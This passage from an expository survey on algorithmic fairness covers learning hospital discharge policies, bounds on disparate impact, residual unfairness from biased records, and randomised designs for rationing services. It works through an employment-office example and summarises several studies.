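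In one model of hospital discharge, patients arrive every day, and a longer stay lowers a patient's risk of readmission but makes the hospital more crowded. The hospital does not know the true risks, so it estimates them from the readmissions of past patients, each of whom shows the result of only one length of stay. If it always discharges some group after two days, it never learns how much a third day would help them.

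The study compares four discharge policies:

| Policy | Whom the hospital discharges each day |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Everyone whose estimated risk is below a set level |
| State-aware threshold | The lowest-risk patients first, until the expected cost of readmission outweighs the relief from crowding |
| Maximum stay | Only patients who have stayed the maximum of eight days |
| Discharge-up-to | The patients who would benefit least from staying longer, until a target number remain |

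The discharge-up-to policy ranks patients by what they would gain from more time in hospital, while the two threshold policies rank them by risk. Liu, Schechtman and colleagues prove that, if arrivals vary randomly, the discharge-up-to policy gives every kind of patient some chance of every length of stay. After a day with no arrivals, the hospital is already at its target and discharges no one, so some patients stay longer than usual, and after a rush of arrivals it has to discharge others early. As the data accumulate, the hospital's risk estimates approach the true values whatever errors it started with, if its statistical model has the right form. If the form is wrong, the hospital also has to weight the data by each patient's chance of discharge.

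The variation in arrivals is essential because without it the hospital may never correct its initial estimates. Suppose that one patient from each of two groups arrives every day and the hospital aims to keep four. Because of these estimates, it discharges members of the first group after four days and members of the second after two. Every morning it has six patients, discharges one from each group and keeps four, so it never learns whether members of the second group need a third day.

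The researchers tested how quickly the policies learn by simulating 50 rounds of 60 days, with the hospital updating its estimates after each round. The simpler simulation had one group of patients and 50 combinations of true risks and starting estimates. For the more realistic one, the researchers drew patients from the Indiana data from 2010 to 2017, fitted a risk model to those data, and treated that model as the truth. They then built a faulty starting model that understated both African-American patients' risk and how much a longer stay reduces it.

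The table shows the typical error in the estimated risk after the last round, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points. The ranges cover different settings of each policy.

| Policy | Simple simulation | Realistic simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge-up-to | 0.006–0.019 | 0.077–0.098 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.012–0.083 | 0.121–0.129 |
| State-aware threshold | 0.009–0.120 | 0.123–0.162 |
| Maximum stay | 0.120 | 0.183 |

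In the simple simulation, some threshold policies learned almost as well as the discharge-up-to policy when small changes in their estimates happened to vary the day of discharge enough. Others discharged nearly everyone after a similar stay, and their estimates remained badly wrong. In the realistic simulation, the discharge-up-to policy's errors were about a quarter smaller than those of the best threshold policies. It also cut the hospital's total costs by about a third when crowding was the main concern, but had no cost advantage when readmissions mattered much more.

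After 3,000 simulated days, or more than eight years, the estimated risks were still off by 8 to 10 percentage points. The errors shrank for both racial groups, but the gap between the groups' errors did not shrink detectably.

Liu, Schechtman and colleagues measure how much avoidable risk patients still have when they leave, compared with staying the full eight days. Their main fairness result is that the discharge-up-to policy reduced the racial gap in this measure by 38% to 63%. But White patients had been leaving with more avoidable risk, so narrowing the gap mainly reduced their disadvantage, even though the simulation had started with an error about African-American patients. The gap in total readmission costs did not change significantly.

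The employment office could learn in a similar way if the number of places varied. Under its mistaken ranking, members of B get training only when there are more than 600 places. If the old estimates were low because of biased selection or a poor course that the office has since replaced, it could learn from the results in such a year that B's high types gain 0.30. If they were low because the register misses jobs across the border, the new estimates will be too low as well. For the same reason, American hospitals could have retrained their algorithm on costs every year without noticing that it underestimated illness.

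### True differences in gains

B's true gains might instead be 0.09 and 0.06. The office would then have the same estimates and still give all the places to A, but this would be the right decision because no other rule could create more than 100 jobs. A disparity alone is therefore not evidence of biased data.

A real difference in how much groups benefit from treatment can have an unjust cause. Liu, Schechtman and colleagues suggest that African-American patients may benefit less from extra days in hospital because they have less access to care afterwards. If so, keeping them longer is a poor remedy because it exposes them to additional costs and hospital infections. Better aftercare would address the cause and could also make a longer stay more worthwhile.

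The office may not know whether B's low estimates are right, but in this example it loses more jobs by wrongly trusting them than by wrongly rejecting them. If the estimates are wrong and the office trusts them, it loses 20 jobs and learns nothing new about B. If they are right and it trains the 400 high types anyway, it creates 99 jobs instead of 100. With a reliable register and an untrained comparison group, it would also see only 9 extra jobs in B instead of the 30 it had hoped for, and so learn that the low estimates were right.

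## Can fairness be measured and restored when the data are biased?

Suppose the employment office wants to know what share of the people who would find a job only with training get a place, and whether this share is the same in both groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, prove that in general no data can settle this, not even from a randomised trial. A trial measures the average gain, but a gain of 0.30 can mean that training helped 30% of people and harmed nobody, or that it helped 50% and harmed 20%.

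### Bounds on who gets the benefit

The question can be answered if training never leaves anyone without a job they would otherwise have had. The earlier figures for the best unconstrained rule, which reaches 75% of those who would benefit in A and 33% in B, rely on this assumption.

Kallus and Zhou think the assumption is reasonable for programmes that give people something extra, but data cannot test it, and a course that takes up weeks of job search could break it. They therefore work out how far the answer can move. Let $h(x)$ be the share of people of kind $x$ whom training harms. The share who benefit is then $\tau(x)+h(x)$, and the rule reaches

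$$\frac{\text{sum of } (\tau+h) \text{ over the people trained}}{\text{sum of } (\tau+h) \text{ over the whole group}}$$

of those who would benefit. The harm has the same ceiling as in Scauda and colleagues' priority score. The ratio is lowest when all the harm falls on kinds of people whom the rule leaves untrained, since there are then as many missed beneficiaries as possible. It is highest when all the harm falls on the kinds it trains.

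| Largest share of any type that training may harm | Reached in A | Reached in B | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 33% | 42 |
| 5% | 67–78% | 29–37% | 30 to 49 |
| 10% | 60–80% | 25–40% | 20 to 55 |
| No limit | 37.5–83% | 17–50% | −12.5 to 67 |

Without assuming a limit on how many people training harms, the office could not determine which group its rule serves better, even from a perfect trial. But the rule certainly serves group A better as long as no more than 23% of people of any type end up without a job they would have had if not for the training. The office can ask its caseworkers whether a higher share is plausible.

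The same calculation works for places that go to people who would not benefit. If training harms nobody, 44% of the people in A who would not benefit get a place, compared with 23% in B. Kallus and Zhou regard this as one group getting more benefit of the doubt, though for a helpful programme they worry more about the people who would benefit and miss out. They also point out that either gap can arise under an efficient rule, because the recorded characteristics may predict benefit more accurately in one group than in another, and that the institution usually chose which characteristics to record.

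They applied the bounds to a French experiment that randomly offered job-seekers a public counselling and training programme. The two arms they compared had about 7,950 people, including 3,385 in the programme. The programme raised the job rate by 2.3 percentage points. They estimated gains from the programme on half of the data and used the other half to assess rules that treat everyone whose estimated gain is above a cut-off. Among people who would benefit, they found little or no gap by nationality or gender in the chance of getting a place. The gap by age was up to 10 percentage points, with people over 26 less likely to get a place. It was also clearly more common for a young person who would not benefit to rank above an older person who would than for an older person who would not benefit to rank above a young person who would.

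The bands around these figures are unavoidably wide because the programme helps so few people. If the programme harms nobody, it benefits 2.3% of job-seekers, but if it harms 2%, it benefits 4.3%. In the second case, assuming no harm leaves out almost half of the people who benefit, which is the group the audit is about.

### Fair in the sample, unfair in the population

Past decisions also determine who is in the data. Suppose the office's records include everyone in A and all the high types in B, but only 100 of B's 300 low types, because caseworkers required more of people in B before registering them. A rule that trains 80% of the high types and nobody else trains 40% of each group in the records, but 40% of A and 20% of B among all job-seekers.

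Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, use "residual unfairness" to mean the unfairness that remains after a rule is adjusted to be fair on biased data. Their proofs concern yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, adjusted so that creditworthy people in each group have the same chance of approval. If a bank used to lend to members of one group only when they looked exceptionally safe, the creditworthy members in its files have better scores than creditworthy members in general. A cut-off that approves 80% of the creditworthy members in the files will therefore approve a smaller share of the group's creditworthy applicants. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under fairly general conditions, the remaining disadvantage falls on the group that had faced harsher screening.

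They trained a model on records of stops from the New York police's stop-and-frisk programme to predict who was carrying a weapon, then adjusted it to single out the same share of innocent people, 11%, in every racial group. They estimated that, among innocent people in the city's population, the adjusted model would single out 11% of white people, 14% to 15% of Black people and 20% of white Hispanic people.

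Kallus and Zhou reweighted the records to get the city-wide figures. A stop counts for more if people of that race and precinct make up a larger share of the city than of the stops. Designers can use the same weights to make the fairness adjustment itself correct for the whole population. Reweighting requires data on that population, though not on its outcomes. It also assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, being in the records is unrelated to the outcome. For stop-and-frisk, the census supplied only race and precinct, so Kallus and Zhou had to assume that, within each race and precinct, people who were never stopped resembled those who were in every other respect, including officers' reasons for suspicion. That is hard to believe, so the direction of the disparity deserves more trust than its size.

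### Constraints on mismeasured gains

A fairness constraint can offset a bias in the data or make its effects worse. The table shows what happens when the office whose data capture only 30% of B's gains imposes different constraints. In its data, B's high types appear to gain 0.09 and its low types 0.06. The jobs and job rates in the table are the true values.

| Rule based on the recorded gains | Places for A | Places for B | Extra jobs | Job rate in A | Job rate in B |
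|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 400 | 0 | 100 | 67% | 30% |
| Equal treatment rates | 240 | 160 | 114 | 62% | 40.5% |
| Equal recorded gains | 104 | 296 | 100 | 55% | 47% |
| Max-min on recorded job rates | 0 | 400 | 90 | 50% | 52.5% |

When the office must treat the groups at equal rates, it chooses the same rule with the biased data as it would with perfect data. The constraint fixes how many places B gets, so the office needs its estimates only to rank people within each group. Understating every gain in B by the same proportion doesn't change that ranking. If the errors had reversed the ranking within B, its 160 places would have gone to low types and the total would have been 104.

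Requiring equal recorded gains over-corrects. Each real job in B counts as only 0.3 of a job in the data, so the office has to create more than three jobs in B for every one it would otherwise need. The actual gain is 17 jobs per 100 people in B and 5 in A. Someone who wants equal final job rates might welcome this, since the gap shrinks to 8 points, but the office meant to give both groups the same gain and believes it has.

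If the records are right, so that B's true gains are 0.09 and 0.06, requiring equal treatment rates yields 85 jobs instead of 100. The constraint therefore gains the office 14 jobs if the data are wrong and loses 15 if they are right, so it breaks even on average only if the two cases are about equally likely. Training the 400 high types regardless of group is still a much better way to guard against biased data, because it loses only one job if the data are right.

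### A better outcome measure

The direct way to correct the bias is to measure what the data omit. Suppose the register omits jobs across the border, and the office traces 100 employed members of B and finds 30 of them in the register. The register's true coverage of B is then probably between 21% and 39%. Dividing the recorded gains by these figures gives 0.23 to 0.43 for B's high types and 0.15 to 0.29 for its low types. The 400 high types come first at any coverage in that range, so the survey is enough to recover all 120 jobs, even though it leaves the size of the gains quite uncertain.

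The correction assumes that the register misses the same share of jobs among trained and untrained people. If the course leads mostly to jobs across the border, the corrected gain is still too low. The remedy for the American hospital algorithm, predicting diagnosed illness instead of cost, has a similar weakness, because people who see doctors less often also have fewer of their illnesses diagnosed.

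### Rewriting past treatment

If past treatment was unfair, an analyst can try to reconstruct the data that fair treatment would have produced. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does this for loans. They argue that most research on fair lending treats the size and length of a loan as facts about the applicant, even though the bank decides them. Harsh terms can cause a borrower to default, and a model trained on the records will then predict a higher risk of default for similar applicants.

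Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a model of how a person's group and other characteristics influence the loan terms, and how all of these influence repayment.
2. For each member of the disadvantaged group, estimate the terms that they would have got in the other group, keeping whatever is peculiar to that person unchanged.
3. Replace the recorded terms with these, and the recorded outcome with the one that the model predicts under them. Leave the other group's records as they are.

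The same model can also produce a risk score averaged over a fixed set of loan terms, so that no borrower looks risky because a bank once gave them unfavorable terms.

Using New York mortgage records from 2017, Majumdar and colleagues estimate that women would have received loans about $29,000 larger had they been men. The estimate falls to about $7,000 if only the direct influence of gender changes and applicants' other characteristics stay fixed. Step 2 uses the larger effect, so it also removes any part of the difference that arises through characteristics such as income. Not everyone would call that part discrimination by the bank.

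The advantaged group's terms are not always better. In German credit data, treating women like men would have made their loans 253 marks larger and 1.3 months longer. An estimated 2% of the women who defaulted would have repaid, but 3.5% of those who repaid would have defaulted. Majumdar and colleagues propose the replacement only where the old terms did harm, so it may not apply to these women.

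The method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both terms and repayment, and that some members of each group received the terms in question. In the employment office, the second assumption would fail if all of B's trainees had gone to the poor provider. The model could still predict how B would have done at the good provider, but the prediction would be based on A's results there. Majumdar and colleagues suggest offering the new terms to a small group and checking whether the predictions hold, which any institution that controls its own treatments can do.

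### Unrecorded reasons for past treatment

If caseworkers acted on impressions that they never wrote down, the analyst can still limit how much those impressions mattered, commonly by assuming that unrecorded information multiplied or divided a person's odds of treatment by at most some factor $\Gamma$. In the earlier example, caseworkers trained three-quarters of the motivated people in A and a quarter of the others, and did the reverse in B. Overall they trained half of each type, which is odds of 1. Motivation moved the odds to 3 or to 1/3, so $\Gamma$ is 3.

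A trained person whose chance of being trained appears to be one-half normally gets a weight of 2, meaning they stand for two people. If the true chance could be anywhere from one-quarter to three-quarters, the weight could be anywhere from 1.33 to 4. The analyst finds the highest and lowest gains that weights in this range can produce while still averaging 2.

| | True gain | Apparent gain | Range with $\Gamma = 3$ |
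|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.13 to 0.53 |
| B, high | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.27 to 0.40 |

The ranges contain the true gains, but they are too wide to show whom to train first. If the office cautiously ranks people by the bottom of their ranges, it will still put A's low types ahead of B's high types, as the biased estimates did. This robust approach keeps the office from relying on gains that may not exist, but it does not by itself help the group whose gains the data understate.

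*Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to need. It describes housing officials who learn in conversation that someone is especially vulnerable, house that person, and record only the survey answers. The people left unhoused are therefore less vulnerable than their answers suggest, and a score learned from their outcomes understates the risk for everyone else. The method chooses the score that fits best under the least favourable weights within the limit. It also requires the reweighted people to match the whole population on the recorded characteristics, which rules out many weights that a bound on the odds alone would allow.

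On public datasets with added simulated features, the method reduced calibration error, the mismatch between predicted and actual risk, by up to 28.9% compared with traditional methods and up to 9.8% compared with the best existing method. Edmonds and colleagues contrast these forecasts, which inform a caseworker, with a 2021 method by Kallus and Zhou that chooses the treatment rule itself by its worst-case value.

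An analyst can narrow the set of weights further by assuming that officials used their unrecorded knowledge to make better decisions on average. That assumption may be reasonable for experienced housing staff, but it would be strange in an audit for prejudice.

### Attributes known only in training

Sometimes the unrecorded influence on a decision is simply an attribute that the rule may not use. An analyst who has it in the training data can correct for it there and still learn a blind rule. Tan, Seymour and colleagues (2022), in *RISE*, go further and choose, for each set of permitted characteristics $x$, the treatment with the better worst case across the hidden attribute $s$:

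$$\pi(x) = \arg\max_{t}\; \min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}[\,Y(t) \mid X=x, S=s\,].$$

The hidden attribute can also be a laboratory result that arrives too late. For attributes with many values, the method uses a low quantile instead of the minimum.

Their illustration has two equally common kinds of people, each split evenly between groups 0 and 1. The numbers are average outcomes.

| | First kind, group 0 | First kind, group 1 | Second kind, group 0 | Second kind, group 1 |
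|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 11 | 13 | 5 | 27 |
| Treated | 30 | 0 | 15 | 13 |

A rule that maximises the average treats the first kind and leaves the second untreated, for an average of 15.5. RISE does the opposite, for an average of 13. Tan and colleagues report that the "vulnerable" do much better under RISE, with an average of 14 instead of 2.5. But the vulnerable here are group 1 among the first kind and group 0 among the second, so they don't all belong to the same group. RISE removes the worst outcomes in this example, but it lowers group 0's overall average from 17.5 to 13 and group 1's from 13.5 to 13.

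In three applications, RISE did better than the other rules for the people it defines as vulnerable, the group it is designed to help. The clearest result is for 6,539 patients with sepsis, for whom doctors must decide on drugs to raise blood pressure before two measures of severity are available. Estimated survival among the vulnerable was 92.3% under RISE and 90.8% under the next best rule. Estimated overall survival was lower under RISE, at 97.2%, than under the rule that did best on average, at 98.4%. For a job-training programme with age as the hidden attribute, the improvement was smaller than its standard error.

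RISE assumes that the permitted characteristics and the hidden attribute together account for past treatment. It does not correct wrongly recorded outcomes. It would still work in the employment office if it were extended to handle a limited number of places. B has the lower job rate whether trained or not, so RISE would rank both types by B's recorded gains, 0.09 and 0.06, and train the 400 high types.

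### New data

All these repairs replace missing facts with assumptions. An institution that still assigns treatments can collect the facts instead. Suppose the office takes 50 of the 100 places that it meant for A's low types and gives them by lottery to half of B's 100 high types. If the old estimates are right, this loses half a job. If B's high types really gain 0.30, it adds 10 jobs at once. In that case, the employment rate will be about 30 percentage points higher in the trained half than in the untrained half, with a standard error of 9.5 points, which is enough to cast serious doubt on the old estimate of 0.09. The office must ask these 100 people whether they have work, because the register would contain the same error as before.

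The experiment is expected to lose so few jobs because, by the office's own estimates, the people who lose their places would benefit hardly more than the people who replace them. If the places were taken from A's high types, the office would expect to lose about 10 jobs. This conflict is sharper for institutions that ration by need, since running a lottery to learn whether the programme works means turning away people who look desperate.

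Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, look for the best compromise. Let $u(x)$ be a score for need and $p(x)$ the chance of treatment. Their design solves

$$\min_p\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p(X)} + \frac{1}{1-p(X)}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[p(X)\,u(X)] \ge c, \quad \mathbb{E}[p(X)] \le b.$$

The objective reflects the sampling error of the estimated average effect. The first constraint guarantees a level of service to people in need, and the second is the budget. The objective equals 4 when everyone has an even chance of treatment, 11 when the chance is 0.9 and 101 when it is 0.99. A strong preference for the neediest therefore reduces precision only moderately, but near-certain assignment ruins an experiment. In the best design, the chance of treatment rises with need along an S-shaped curve, so some places that would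 usually go to people just above the cut-off go to people below it.

Wilder and Welle tested this design with the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on records of 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. They scored need by the predicted risk of frequent emergency visits or of a return to jail, and measured service as the share of people headed for such an outcome who would get help. The design achieved 90% of the best possible service with about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as an ordinary trial would need. Rationing strictly by need and comparing people just above and below the cut-off would take 4 to 10 times as many, and would show the effect only for people near the cut-off.

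Wilder and Welle simulated the treatment effects, mostly as a 10% reduction in the bad outcome, so the study shows what such a design could detect, not what the county's programmes achieve. They also limited the difference in service between Black and White people, which hardly reduced precision. They attribute this to the two groups' similar levels of need, and expect a greater loss of precision where need differs more.

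Their main design estimates a single average effect for everyone, so it would not reveal that B's gains are understated. But an institution can restrict the objective to a group it knows little about and concentrate the randomisation there. In an office that had trained only 10 of B's 100 high types, training 50 instead would cut the standard error of their estimated gain from 0.162 to 0.095.

### What an audit can establish

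An auditor's conclusions depend on how the data arose and on whether anyone recorded the protected attribute.

| Question | Trial data | Records of past decisions | No record of the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of each group does the rule treat? | A count | A count | Exact for a blind rule with outside figures, otherwise a range |
| How much does each group gain? | An estimate | An estimate if the records explain past treatment, otherwise a range | Unknown without a new sample |
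| What share of those who would benefit get treated? | A range, or an estimate if treatment harms nobody | A wider range | Unknown without a new sample |

Even the firm entries hold only if the people in the data represent those to whom the rule will apply and the outcome is recorded equally well in every group. A trial guarantees neither condition, as the faulty register showed.

With observational records, it helps to report how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to overturn a finding. In the example of the motivated job-seekers, A's low types appear to gain 20 points more than B's high types. That order becomes uncertain once $\Gamma$ reaches about 1.3, meaning a caseworker's unrecorded impression could have raised someone's chance of training from 50% to 56%. Few people who know how caseworkers work would rule that out, so the auditor should not vouch for the ranking.

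Without the group attribute, an auditor can still check a blind rule's treatment rate in each group if a census or survey shows how the recorded characteristics are distributed there. For example, a rule that trains all high types and no low types trains 25% of B, because 25% of B are high types. This works only because the rule cannot depend on group membership. Caseworkers' decisions can, so if they had trained 200 of the 400 high types and 200 of the 600 low types at their own discretion, B's treatment rate could be anything from 0 to 75%.

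To narrow such a range, the auditor has to ask some people which group they belong to. A small sample can be enough for treatment rates. With 100 people from each group, a 25-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points. Estimating gains, as before, requires far larger samples, so an office that never asks about group membership may find out that it treats B less often but not whether this makes B worse off.
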